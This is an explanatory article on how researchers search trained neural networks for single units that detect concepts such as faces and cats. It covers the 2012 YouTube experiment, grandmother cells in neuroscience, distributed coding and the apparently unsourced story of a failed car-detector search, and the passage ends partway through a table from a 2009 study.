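# Looking for concept detectors in the units of a trained neural network, and why some are not found

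## What a hidden unit is and what makes it a detector

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into a guess at what it shows. It does this through thousands or millions of small calculations, each of which is called a unit, or artificial neuron. The details of these calculations come from training, in which the program adjusts itself on many examples, instead of being written by hand. After training, researchers can check the units one at a time to see whether any responds to something a person would recognise, such as a face. A unit that does is usually called a detector.

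*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (Le, Ranzato and colleagues, 2012), a well-known search for concept detectors, described units for faces, human bodies and cats in a network trained on unlabelled YouTube images. A search for a car unit reportedly failed. What such a failure could mean depends on what a unit is and what it must do to count as a detector.

### Units, weights and layers

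A unit takes in several numbers and multiplies each by a weight, a number that sets how much that input counts and in which direction. It adds up the results, adds one more fixed number (the bias), and puts the total through a simple rule. A common rule turns any negative total into zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

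Take a unit that receives four pixels arranged in a square, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its weights are +1 for the two pixels on the left and −1 for the two on the right, and its bias is −0.5. If the left pixels are 0.9 and 0.8 and the right pixels 0.1 and 0.2, the total is 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9. Other patches give other results:

| Patch | Left pixels (top, bottom) | Right pixels (top, bottom) | Total | Activation |
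|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bright left, dark right | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Evenly bright | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bright top, dark bottom | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Dark left, bright right | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.8 | −1.9 | 0 |
| Faint edge, brighter on the left | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| One bright pixel, top left | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

This is a small detector for vertical edges with the bright side on the left. It does not respond to plain brightness or to edges that run the other way. It is imperfect because a faint edge and a lone bright pixel both produce 0.3, so the output alone cannot distinguish them.

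A network's units are arranged in layers. Units in the first layer receive the pixels, units in the next layer receive the activations of the first, and so on up to an output layer that gives the answer. The layers in between are the hidden layers. AlexNet, the main image classifier studied in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020), ends with two hidden layers of 4,096 units each and an output layer of 1,000 units, one for each category. Depth matters because later units can combine the activations of earlier ones. A unit with positive weights on a vertical-edge unit and a horizontal-edge unit responds most strongly when both are active, as they might be at a corner, and several more layers of such combinations could in principle produce a unit that responds to faces.

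### Training with and without labels

The weights start as random numbers. In training with labels, every image comes with its correct category. The program computes an answer, measures how far off it is, and works out for each weight whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would shrink the error. It changes all the weights a little in those directions, then repeats the process with more images. For a picture of a tiger shark, AlexNet's target is 1 at the tiger shark output and 0 at the other 999, so the designers decided what each output unit should respond to.

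Hidden units have no targets of their own, so nobody decides in advance what each one should detect. Training adjusts their weights to reduce the error in the network's output. Even if a butterfly detector would be useful, any unit in a fully connected layer could fill that role, because swapping two units along with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The random starting weights determine which unit does. Anyone who wants to know what a hidden unit responds to therefore has to examine it in the trained network.

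Training without labels (unsupervised learning) removes the categories altogether, and the image itself becomes the target. An autoencoder, for example, turns an image into an internal code and then tries to rebuild the image from that code. Since a network with enough room could simply copy its input, designers often add a penalty for activity, which favours codes in which few units are active at once:

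error = sum of (rebuilt pixel − original pixel)² + λ × (penalty for activity)

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Le and colleagues trained their network on an objective of this general form, which makes no reference to faces. If a face unit emerges anyway, it must have come from training the network to reconstruct images while keeping the penalty low, and the experimenters discover it only afterwards, using labelled test images.

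### Edge cells and grandmother cells

The practice of asking what a single unit responds to comes from neuroscience. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, recorded from single cells in anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. Of 303 cells, 233 had receptive fields they called simple, with areas where light raised the cell's firing next to areas where light lowered it. Some cells had just one area of each kind, and the stationary stimulus they responded to most was an edge exactly on the boundary between the two. Shifting or turning the edge slightly usually weakened the response greatly. The toy unit above, with positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other, is a crude version of such a cell.

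Finding these cells took some luck. The two researchers began with circular spots of light and darkness, which worked well elsewhere in the visual system, but the cortical cells did not respond. Then in 1958, after hours of recording from one cell, they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and the cell fired rapidly. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, quotes Hubel as saying that it "went off like a machine gun". The earlier failures were due to the choice of stimulus, though they had seemed to reflect a property of the cells. A search for a concept in a network may likewise fail because of the inputs used to test the units.

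Hubel and Wiesel also found 70 cells of a more complex type, some of which responded to a slit of light at the right angle almost wherever it fell within the receptive field. Cells may become more selective for shape and less sensitive to position from one stage to the next. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in 1967 that this progression ends in "gnostic" neurons, single cells for complex things such as faces or hands. Gross (2002), in *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"*, traces the more famous name, "grandmother cell", to a story that Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon finds some 18,000 cells that respond only to a person's mother, however displayed, and removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but no longer has any concept of his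 own. The surgeon then turns to cells that respond to a person's grandmother.

The grandmother cell conjecture is that the brain represents a specific, complex thing with one or more cells that respond only to that thing. For decades, textbooks used it mostly as a straw man. Gross's laboratory had found monkey cells that fired selectively to faces and hands, but even the most selective face cells usually also fired, more weakly, to a variety of other faces.

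Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) revived the conjecture in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*. They recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could locate the source of their seizures. Patients first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects. When a picture excited a cell, the team later showed three to eight different views of the same person or thing. Out of 993 recorded signals (343 from single cells, the others from small groups that the equipment could not separate), 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to varied views of the same person or thing. One cell responded to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own and hardly or not at all to the 80 other pictures, some of which showed her with Brad Pitt. A cell in another patient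 responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name.

The team declined to call these cells grandmother cells, though they look very much like them. This was partly because some of the cells responded to two different people. The team also had only about half an hour per session and fewer than 120 pictures. If a cell had only one trigger, they would have been extremely unlikely to find it in that time, so each cell probably has several.

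Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) quantified this argument in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*. From 1,425 recorded signals, they estimated that a typical cell responds to about 0.54% of the things a person can recognise. If a person knows 10,000 to 30,000 things, a typical cell would respond to 50 to 150 of them, and each thing would activate around 5 million cells. Suppose a cell responds to 100 things out of 20,000, and a researcher shows it 88 unrelated pictures. The chance that it responds to none of them is 0.995⁸⁸, or about 64%. The chance that it responds to exactly one is about 28%, and to two or more about 7%. So among the cells that respond to any of the pictures, about four in five will appear to respond to only one thing, even though each responds to 100.

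Neuroscientists still disagree about what these cells encode, but none of the following work requires a cell to respond to only one thing. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe a cell that fired to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, though all three acted in *Rocky* films. They interpret this as an association formed by the patient's own experience. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025), with recordings from 3,173 neurons, supports a rival view in which each cell responds to a region in a space of visual features. Yan and Hayden (2026) report hippocampal neurons that respond to many unrelated words.

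### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a unit a face detector may be claiming up to three things: that it responds to faces, that it responds to little else, and that the network uses it. One of these can be true when another is false, so each needs its own test.

To test whether a unit responds to a concept, a researcher shows the network many images that contain the concept and counts how many push the unit's activation above some threshold. But a unit with a high activation for every image would score perfectly on this test. To establish that the unit responds to little else, the researcher must also count how many distractors, images without the concept, push its activation above the same threshold.

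Gale and colleagues found a hidden unit in AlexNet for which the two counts differ widely. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed Monarch butterflies, which on their own would suggest a butterfly detector. But the full set of 721,536 images contained 1,241 Monarchs, so a threshold that selects only those 60 images misses 1,182 of them. The unit's activation was zero for 72 Monarchs. A lower threshold catches more Monarchs, but then nearly all the images above it show something else. Only about one image in 580 shows a Monarch, so if just 5% of the other images passed the threshold, they would number about 36,000, against at most 1,241 Monarchs. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other categories. They grant that what counts as a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology, though it is hard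 to see a useful definition that this unit would meet.

Neither count shows whether the network uses the unit. Testing that requires intervening, as Lettvin's surgeon did. The standard method is ablation, which means switching the unit off and seeing what the network can no longer do. *What One Neuron Knows*, an article from DeepLearning.AI on experiments by David Bau's team, describes a network that generates pictures of kitchens. Removing a single unit associated with trees cut the number of trees in its pictures by 53.3%. However, Gale and colleagues cite work by Morcos and others in which highly selective units were not especially important to a network's performance.

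The same doubt applies to the brain recordings, which measured when the Aniston cell fired but not whether the patient needed it to recognise her. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing*, a paper accepted in 2016, argues that such cells have no causal role, partly because its authors found no reported case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise one highly familiar object. The lack of such cases seems weak evidence, because if there are thousands of cells for each familiar thing, as in Lettvin's story, an injury would have to destroy all of them and spare their neighbours before anyone noticed.

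### One unit or a pattern over many

The alternative to a grandmother cell is distributed coding, in which no single unit stands for the concept and the pattern of activation across a group does. Here is a layer of three units that represents three concepts in this way:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | B + C − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

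Each unit responds to two of the three concepts, so a search that examines one unit at a time finds no detector for any of them. The layer still separates cars from the other two concepts. As the last column shows, a unit in the next layer with weights −1, +1 and +1 would respond only to cars. Even if no such unit exists, the layer contains the information needed to identify cars, and the search has missed it.

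Patterns can also represent more concepts with the same number of units. Three on-off units can form eight different patterns, but they cover only three concepts if each unit stands for one. Related arrangements let a network store more concepts than it has units, which is called superposition. The drawback is that patterns can become ambiguous when concepts appear together. If each of three units switches on for a different pair of the concepts face, cat and car, then any two of those concepts together give the pattern 1, 1, 1, and later layers cannot distinguish the combinations. Gale and colleagues describe small networks, built by Bowers and others to model short-term memory, that had to hold several words at once. Some of their units responded to only one letter or word. When the same researchers trained a network on words one at a time, no such units appeared.

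Real codes can fall anywhere between the extremes. Waydo and colleagues define the scale by the share of all stimuli that excite a cell, from a single stimulus for a grandmother cell to half of them for a fully distributed code. Their figure of 0.54% is much nearer the grandmother end, but still means that millions of cells are active for each thing. Where a code falls can also depend on what one looks for. Gerken and colleagues (2025) recorded from neurons in the human medial temporal lobe during an 83-minute film and found only a few that were individually selective in the classic way, but they could work out from the population as a whole which characters were present. A subset of selective neurons was enough to identify visual transitions in the film.

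## Face, body and cat units in a network trained on unlabelled YouTube images

Le and colleagues started from the idea of the grandmother cell and asked whether a unit selective for something as complex as a face could arise in a network trained without labels. In 2012, researchers normally trained face detectors on photographs in which people had marked the faces, and training without labels had mostly produced units that detected edges and blobs. The team suspected that scale was part of the reason. Researchers usually shrank their images and networks so that training would finish in a practical time, and a small network trained on small images may never learn to detect whole objects.

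### The images and the network

The training set held one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, as colour images of 200 by 200 pixels. Similar experiments typically used images of 32 by 32 pixels, about a fortieth of the area. To estimate how common faces were, Le and colleagues ran the face detector in OpenCV, a free library of vision software, on 100,000 random patches of 60 by 60 pixels from the frames. It found faces in fewer than 3% of them. The share of whole frames containing a face is probably much higher, because each frame has room for many such patches, but nobody had chosen the images for their faces. A network built by Lee and others in 2009 had also learned to detect faces without labels, but it was trained only on aligned photographs of faces, so whoever assembled them had already done much of the work of labelling.

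Each image passes through three stages of the same design, each with three layers, for nine layers in all. The first layer consists of filters, units that compute a weighted sum over a small window (18 by 18 pixels) and do not set negative sums to zero. Many image networks reuse the same filter at every position, but this one has separate weights for each position, which is a large part of why it has so many weights.

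Each unit in the second layer pools the filter responses from a 5 by 5 neighbourhood by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. *Tera-scale deep learning* (Le, 2012), a set of talk slides, illustrates the purpose with two filters that detect the same edge at different positions. The filters output 1 and 0 when the edge is at the first position, and 0 and 1 when it is at the second. The pooled response is 1 in both cases, because √(1² + 0²) = √(0² + 1²) = 1. The pooling unit therefore responds to the edge wherever it falls in the neighbourhood, much like the complex cells that Hubel and Wiesel found in cats.

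The third layer evens out contrast. It subtracts a weighted average of the surrounding responses from each pooled response, then divides the result by the typical size of the responses nearby (or by 0.01, if that is larger). A faint edge in a dim picture then gives about the same value as a strong edge in a bright one. A negative activation means the response was weaker than the average around it.

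Each stage takes the previous stage's output as its input, so the second stage can combine pooled edges and the third can combine those combinations, over increasingly large parts of the image. The network has about a billion weights (1.15 billion, according to the conference slides of Le and colleagues), while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. The human visual cortex is about a million times larger in number of neurons and synapses.

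### What the training rewards

For every image x, training tries to make this sum small:

‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

W₁ holds the filter weights, so W₁ᵀx is the list of filter responses. W₂ holds the weights that turn those responses back into an image. The first term is therefore the reconstruction error, which is small only if the responses keep most of what was in the image.

In the second term, Hⱼ picks out the filters that feed pooling unit j. Each square root is one pooled response, and the term sums them. The small constant ε keeps the square root smooth near zero, and Le and colleagues set λ to 0.1. In the second and third stages, x is the output of the stage below instead of the image. The training objective is the sum over all three stages.

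Penalising pooled responses has a different effect from penalising filters one by one. Take four filters in two pools of two, and ignore ε. In each of these cases the squared responses add up to 25:

| Filters in pool 1 | Filters in pool 2 | Penalty before multiplying by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0 and 0 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
| 3 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 2.5 | 3.5 + 3.5 ≈ 7.1 |

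The penalty is lowest when the activity falls in a single pool, so training favours codes in which few pools are active at once and filters that tend to be active together share a pool. Because the pools are fixed, training can only group filters this way by changing what they detect. Neighbouring filters end up detecting related patterns, and the pooling unit above them responds to all of these patterns. This gives the network some tolerance to shifts and distortions without anyone specifying which ones.

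The penalty would be useless by itself, because setting every weight to zero minimizes it. Older versions of the method prevented this by forcing the filters to be perpendicular to one another (as lists of weights), which rules out having more filters than input numbers. Le, Karpenko and colleagues (2011), in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, replaced that rule with the reconstruction term. They also found that when the old rule applied only among filters at the same position, filters at neighbouring positions often became copies of each other. The reconstruction term covers the whole image and prevented this copying, presumably because a copy adds little to what the other filters already reconstruct.

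Faces recur across millions of frames, so a face unit could plausibly help to rebuild the input from a few active pools.

Training used 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores. Each copy of the network occupied 169 machines, and five copies trained in parallel on different parts of the data, exchanging weight updates through a central store. Training lasted three days according to the paper, but a week according to the slides.

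### Searching the trained network for a face unit

Labels enter only at this point. Le and colleagues assembled 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces from a collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild. The other 23,974 were distractors drawn at random from ImageNet, a large database of labelled photographs. The team resized the images to fit the area that a unit at the top of the network can see. Then, for each unit:

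1. They ran all 37,000 images through the network and noted the unit's lowest and highest activation.
2. They placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between those two values. For a unit whose activations ran from −2.1 to 2.1, the thresholds would be −1.9, −1.7 and so on up to 1.9.
3. At each threshold they treated every image above it as a "face" and every image below it as "not a face", and worked out the share of correct answers.
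4. They kept the best of the 20 results as the unit's accuracy.

The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly, or about 30,200. Always answering "not a face" would score 64.8%, because it is correct for all 23,974 distractors, so the unit got some 6,300 more images right than this baseline. Its activation was mostly above zero for faces and mostly below zero for distractors, though the two groups overlapped. The images that activated it most were faces, and the image that the team computed to maximize its activation also showed a face.

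The team also checked whether the unit tolerates changes in how a face appears. They shifted and rescaled ten face images, and used ten more series of photographs in which a head turns away from the camera. The average response held up well in all three tests, though ten faces is a small sample for each. Turning a head changes which parts of the face are visible, and no simple operation on the pixels can undo that. A network that reuses its filters at every position tolerates some shifts by design, but the tolerance to turned heads here had to come from training.

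### Ruling out simpler explanations

Picking the best of a great many units, each at the best of 20 thresholds, will give an accuracy above the base rate even if no unit has anything to do with faces. Le and colleagues measured this effect by running the same search on the network before training, when all its weights were random. The best unit reached 67.0%, so luck in the search accounts for perhaps two of the 17 percentage points between the face unit and the base rate.

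The test may also have been easy, since photographs of faces resemble each other and a crude template might separate them from random objects without a deep network. To check this, the team took 100,000 random patches from the training images and used each one as a template, scoring every test image by how closely it matched. The same 20-threshold search gave 74.0% for the best template, which the paper calls the best linear filter. Of all the controls, this came closest to the trained unit. A single patch from a YouTube frame achieved more than half of the face unit's advantage over the 64.8% base rate, although finding that patch required labels. The trained unit did clearly better at 81.7%, but the 74.0% result is a fairer baseline than the base rate for judging what the network added.

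The remaining comparisons concern the design of the network and the choice of algorithm:

| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best unit, random weights | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 3 layers | 72.3% | 71.2% | 67.5% |
| Ordinary autoencoder, 6 layers | 70.9% | 69.8% | 68.3% |
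| K-means clustering | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Best unit, no contrast normalisation | 78.5% | 71.8% | 69.3% |
| Best unit, full network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

Depth mattered, since the best first-layer unit did worse than the best template. Computing power alone was not enough, because the ordinary autoencoders and the clustering method also ran on 1,000 machines for three days and none of them matched the template on faces. The exact settings mattered little. Le, Ranzato and colleagues report in an *Appendix* (2012) that accuracy for faces changed only slightly when they varied the filter windows between 12 and 20 pixels and the number of filter sets between 6 and 10.

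In the most informative control, Le and colleagues ran the OpenCV face detector over the training frames, discarded every frame in which it found a face, and retrained the network. The best unit then reached 72.5% on the face test, nine points lower than before and slightly below the best template. Removing contrast normalisation had lowered the score by only three points. If the original unit had been responding to some general property of photographs, such as a light oval on a darker background, retraining should have produced a similar unit, because many other things have that property.

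This control has some gaps. The team did not report how many frames they discarded, or retrain the network with an equal number of random frames removed, so part of the drop could come from having less data. The OpenCV detector must also have missed some faces, which would make the drop smaller than if every face had been removed. There are no repeat runs from different random starting weights to show how much the best accuracy varies by chance. These gaps seem unlikely to overturn the conclusion that the face unit depended on faces in the training set, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

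### Bodies, cats and ImageNet

After finding a face unit, Le and colleagues looked for units that detected cats and human bodies, which they believed were also common on YouTube. They kept the proportion of images with and without the concept the same as in the face test, so always answering "absent" would still be correct 64.8% of the time. The cat test had 10,000 cat faces and 18,409 distractors from ImageNet. The body test had 13,026 images with people and 23,974 without, all in black and white, from a pedestrian-detection benchmark.

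The best units reached 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cats (a second table in the paper gives 76.8% and 74.6%), which makes them weaker detectors than the face unit. But the best templates also did much worse on these concepts than on faces. They scored only about three points above the base rate, presumably because cats and people in the street vary too much for any one template to fit. A template could therefore achieve less than half of the body and cat units' advantage over the base rate, but more than half of the face unit's. In that sense, the body and cat units are better evidence than the face unit that the network had learned something a template could not supply.

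The body and cat tests have matching base rates, but they are still hard to compare because a body unit had to tell pedestrians from other images in the same benchmark, while a cat unit had to tell cat faces from random objects. The team did not repeat the most informative control, which would have meant training without cats or without people, and did not measure how common cats and bodies were in the frames. It is therefore reasonable to think that the network found these concepts because they were common, but this is untested beyond the one experiment on faces.

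The project became publicly known for its cat unit, although this was the weakest of the three. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, an announcement on Google's blog, Dean and Ng (2012) compared the network to a "newborn brain" that had watched YouTube for a week. They wrote that they had expected it to learn common objects, and that one of its units had learned to respond strongly to cats. Results for three concepts are limited evidence for judging that expectation. The research paper gives no result for cars, so the reported failure of the car search can't be compared numerically with the results for these three.

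The announcement also highlighted a separate result, a 70% improvement on ImageNet. Le and colleagues added an output layer to a network pretrained on unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet images, then trained the whole network further with ImageNet's labels. It chose the right category out of about 22,000 for 15.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for the best earlier system. The same network trained only on labelled images, from random starting weights, reached 13.6%, so about two thirds of the improvement came from the network's size and design. The other third came from pretraining on unlabelled images, but this gives little idea of how much the face, body and cat units contributed, because the later training could change every weight.

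### Finding faces by clustering small patches

People point cameras at things, so faces and cats in video frames tend to be whole and near the middle of the picture, which could have made the task easier. Coates, Karpathy and Ng (2012) removed most of this bias in *Emergence of Object-Selective Features in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. They downloaded the thumbnails of 1.4 million YouTube videos, reduced them to small grey images, and cut out 57 million patches of 32 by 32 pixels at random positions and sizes. Most patches showed clutter or fragments of objects, and the team estimated that far fewer than one in a thousand contained a well-framed face.

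Their method was also much simpler. K-means clustering groups similar patches and represents each group by a typical pattern, which serves as a filter. The first layer learned 6,400 such filters from pieces of 8 by 8 pixels. To build each pool, the program picked a filter at random, added every filter that closely resembled it, then every filter that closely resembled one of those, and stopped when the two least similar members were too far apart. A pooling unit outputs the strongest response in its group. With 128 pools at each of 16 positions, every patch became a list of 2,048 numbers, and a second round of K-means on those lists produced 150,000 new units. All this took three days on 30 machines with 240 processor cores, compared with the 16,000 cores that Le and colleagues used.

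Coates, Karpathy and Ng looked for face units by testing each unit on tens of thousands of faces and several hundred thousand other images. They scored each unit by the area under its precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall for every threshold on the unit's response. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that show a face, and recall is the share of all faces that are above it. A perfect detector would score 100%, and a unit that responded at random would score roughly the share of test images that show faces. These percentages cannot be compared with the accuracies in the earlier experiments.

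| Detector | Trained with labels? | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Best unit from K-means directly on 32 by 32 patches | No | 64% |
| Linear classifier on the pixels | Yes | 77% |
| Pooled unit, second layer | No | 80% |
| Best second-layer unit | No | 86% |

The best unit, which had learned without labels, beat a classifier trained on half of the labelled images. But the classifier could only compute one weighted sum of the pixels, which cannot capture a face at many positions and sizes however good the labels are. The 86% therefore reflects the value of having several layers more than the value of learning without labels, and the team say much the same.

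The first row of the table supports this reading. K-means applied directly to whole patches reached 64%, but only on a smaller training set with more faces. On the full set it learned only edges and arcs, and scored about 45%. The clustering method that Le and colleagues used as a comparison had the similar fault of working on whole images, shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels. Good face units appeared when the same kind of algorithm was used in two layers with a pooling step between them. Both successful systems apply filters, then pooling, then more filters, and this arrangement seems to matter more than the objective used to train them.

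The pooled unit in the table is a group of face units for different positions and sizes. Despite its lower score, it found faces in a much wider range of settings than any one of its members. Coates, Karpathy and Ng think the labelled test images were less varied than the faces it could detect, in which case 80% understates its quality.

Only a handful of the 150,000 units were good face detectors. The team searched only for face detectors, because faces were the most common object in the thumbnails, and they describe capturing more classes as an unsolved problem of scale. If it took tens of millions of patches and 150,000 units to produce a few face detectors, detectors for rarer or more varied objects may well have required more than this system had.

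### A cheaper copy and a larger one

A year later, Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, rebuilt the original nine-layer network on graphics processors, which are good at large numbers of simple calculations. Three machines could train a network of this size in a couple of days. They collected 10 million new YouTube thumbnails and kept the central square of each. Their version had 1.8 billion weights and used nearly the same objective as the original. They tested it on 13,152 faces and 48,000 distractors, weighted to give a base rate of 64.7%, almost the same as before.

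They then used 16 machines to train a network with 11.2 billion weights on the same images, and the best units got worse:

| Concept | Le and colleagues, about 1 billion weights | 1.8 billion weights | 11.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 81.7% | 88.2% | 86.5% |
| Human bodies | 76.7% | 80.2% | 74.5% |
| Cats | 74.8% | 73.0% | 69.4% |

The best unit in a network with random weights scored 64.8% for all three concepts, so chance played almost no part in these results. The replication used new images and new software, so it is good evidence that this kind of training produced the face, body and cat units. It is not fully independent, because Andrew Ng was an author of all three papers and Quoc Le helped reproduce the original results.

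The drop in the larger network surprised Coates, Huval and colleagues, and they did not find the cause. Besides the increase in size, the filters in the second and third stages covered a wider area. Adding nonlinear steps and tuning the settings helped slightly. They point out that the design had hardly changed since the network with a billion weights, and suggest that networks this large may need new training algorithms or new methods of analysis. If the problem is the method of analysis, the larger network may have learned about cats and bodies just as well, but in a form that a search through single units does not detect. They did not test this.

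The team first trained the smaller network one stage at a time. Training all the stages together afterwards reduced the training error further but did not improve the results for the detectors. This is further evidence that, past some point, rebuilding the input more accurately does not produce a better face unit.

A search for a cat unit can succeed in one network and fail in another trained on the same images with the same objective. The best cat unit scored 73.0% in one network, but in a larger one, given the same test, the best score was less than five points above the base rate. A team that had trained only the larger network, and had decided beforehand that a detector must reach 70%, would have reported that it contained no cat unit.

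### What has replaced this kind of training

For several years after 2012, training with labels was the dominant approach. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo et al., 2025) traces the start of the deep learning boom to AlexNet, which learned from ImageNet's labels in the same year as the YouTube experiment. Later networks such as CLIP learned from images paired with their captions. Training on images alone returned as self-supervised learning, in which the training targets come from the images themselves.

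One branch of this work still trains networks to rebuild pixels. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) hide random patches covering about 75% of each image and train the network to fill them in. The network cannot copy patches it does not receive, so hiding them largely replaces the penalty on activity that the YouTube network needed. The DINO family is now the more common choice. These networks learn to match the outputs of a second "teacher" network instead of rebuilding pixels. The largest DINOv3 network has 7 billion weights, and *UltraBench 2* (2026), a comparison of image networks for ultrasound, gives its training set as 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. *CorrCLIPv2* (2026) still treats DINOv3 as the latest step in this line of work.

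Training networks to rebuild pixels remains competitive, however. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a masked autoencoder trained on 2 billion web images. It matched or beat a DINOv3 network of similar size at several tasks, such as judging distances from a single photograph.

Researchers also judge these networks differently. Siméoni and colleagues track the field's progress with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a whole layer at once, so a network can score well even if no single unit detects any class. The choice of layer also matters. Yang and colleagues note that in a masked autoencoder with 32 blocks of layers, the most useful features can appear as early as the 20th block, and they suspect that the later blocks handle the details of rebuilding pixels. The 2012 figures are for the best unit in the highest layer,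 which could be the wrong layer to search in such a network.

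## The car detector that was not found

The reported failure of the car search appears to have no first-hand source. Neither Le and colleagues nor Coates and colleagues, who rebuilt the network in 2013, report a test for cars. Ng's long set of talk slides, *Deep Learning* (2013), presents a face unit, a cat unit and a pedestrian unit. His slide on common criticisms of unsupervised learning would have been a natural place to mention a class the network had missed, but he concedes there only that researchers do not understand the learned features. The abstract of Le's doctoral thesis, *Scalable feature learning* (2013), is about making training simpler and faster, and does not mention a search for cars.

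The team's material does mention cars, but to explain labelled data. The announcement on Google's blog said that engineers building a system to tell cars from motorcycles would normally start by collecting tens of thousands of pictures with one label or the other. Ng's slides also use cars and motorcycles. Someone may later have misremembered this example as an experiment, though that is a guess. A member of the team may also have described a failed car search in a talk or conversation that left no public record.

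Second-hand accounts of the project get other details wrong. Slate's *In Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough, Google Computers Teach Themselves To Spot Cats* (2012) attributes the 82% accuracy on faces to unsupervised learning followed by supervised training, but the face unit came from a network trained without labels. The car story could be true, but repetition is not enough evidence for it.

### How the team chose its concepts

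Ng described how the team chose to look for cats in a 2012 interview with NPR, WUOT's *A Massive Google Network Learns To Identify — Cats*. The team asked what appears often in YouTube videos, thought of cats, and checked whether any unit responded strongly to pictures of cats and to nothing else. Ng was sure that the network had learned "tons of other things", and said that cats were just one thing the team happened to look for and found.

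That remark is compatible with any number of unsuccessful searches. The team published results for three concepts, all of them found, but did not report how many it tried. A missing car unit would be surprising after three successes in three attempts, which would suggest that the network had a unit for most common objects, but unremarkable after three in thirty. The choice of concepts probably also depended on the available data, since each test needed thousands of labelled images and all three used collections that other researchers had already assembled.

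A search that starts from a list of concepts also misses concepts that nobody thought to list. Jeff Dean, who helped oversee the project, told Slate that the network had learned many concepts that mean little to people, such as "tool-like objects oriented at 30 degrees", which included spatulas and needle-nose pliers. The conference slides of Le and colleagues show thirteen more features, labeled with numbers instead of names.

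If a single unit produced the response in the tool example, it would do badly in a test for spatulas, because it would miss spatulas at other angles and respond to pliers. It would still be responding consistently to something. A network could divide up cars in the same way, with one unit that responds to cars seen from a certain angle and to other objects of that shape. A search for "car" would give that unit a poor score.

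Ng has since said, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Andrew Ng*, that the early Google Brain team, which grew out of this work, was right about scale but put too much effort into learning without labels. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had helped to persuade him that such learning mattered with an argument sketched on a napkin around 2005. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for roughly 10⁹ seconds. If each connection stores one bit, the brain has to learn 10¹⁴ / 10⁹ = 100,000 bits per second. Parents can't supply labels that fast, so most of what people know must come from unlabelled experience. Ng calls the argument crude. Even if it is right, it gives no reason to expect a network to learn any particular class, let alone have a unit that detects it.

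### A network that saw only cars

The method that learned to detect faces from aligned photographs in 2009 also learned about cars without labels. In *Convolutional Deep Belief Networks for Scalable Unsupervised Learning of Hierarchical Representations*, Lee, Grosse and colleagues (2009) trained their network one layer at a time to assign a high probability to its training images. As in the YouTube network, a penalty favoured having few units active at once.

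The first layer learned edges from photographs of natural scenes. The team trained the second and third layers on up to 100 images from a single category of Caltech-101, a collection of labelled photographs of objects. The training data did not include the object's position in each picture. When the category was cars, the second layer's 40 filters learned to represent parts of cars, and the third layer's 24 filters combined these parts into larger structures.

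Lee and colleagues then compared three such networks, trained on faces, motorbikes and cars. They tested how well individual units in each one could distinguish among the three categories, and scored each unit by the area under its precision-recall curve, from 0 to 1. These are the averages for each layer:

| Layer | Faces | Motorbikes | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Second | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
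| Third | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

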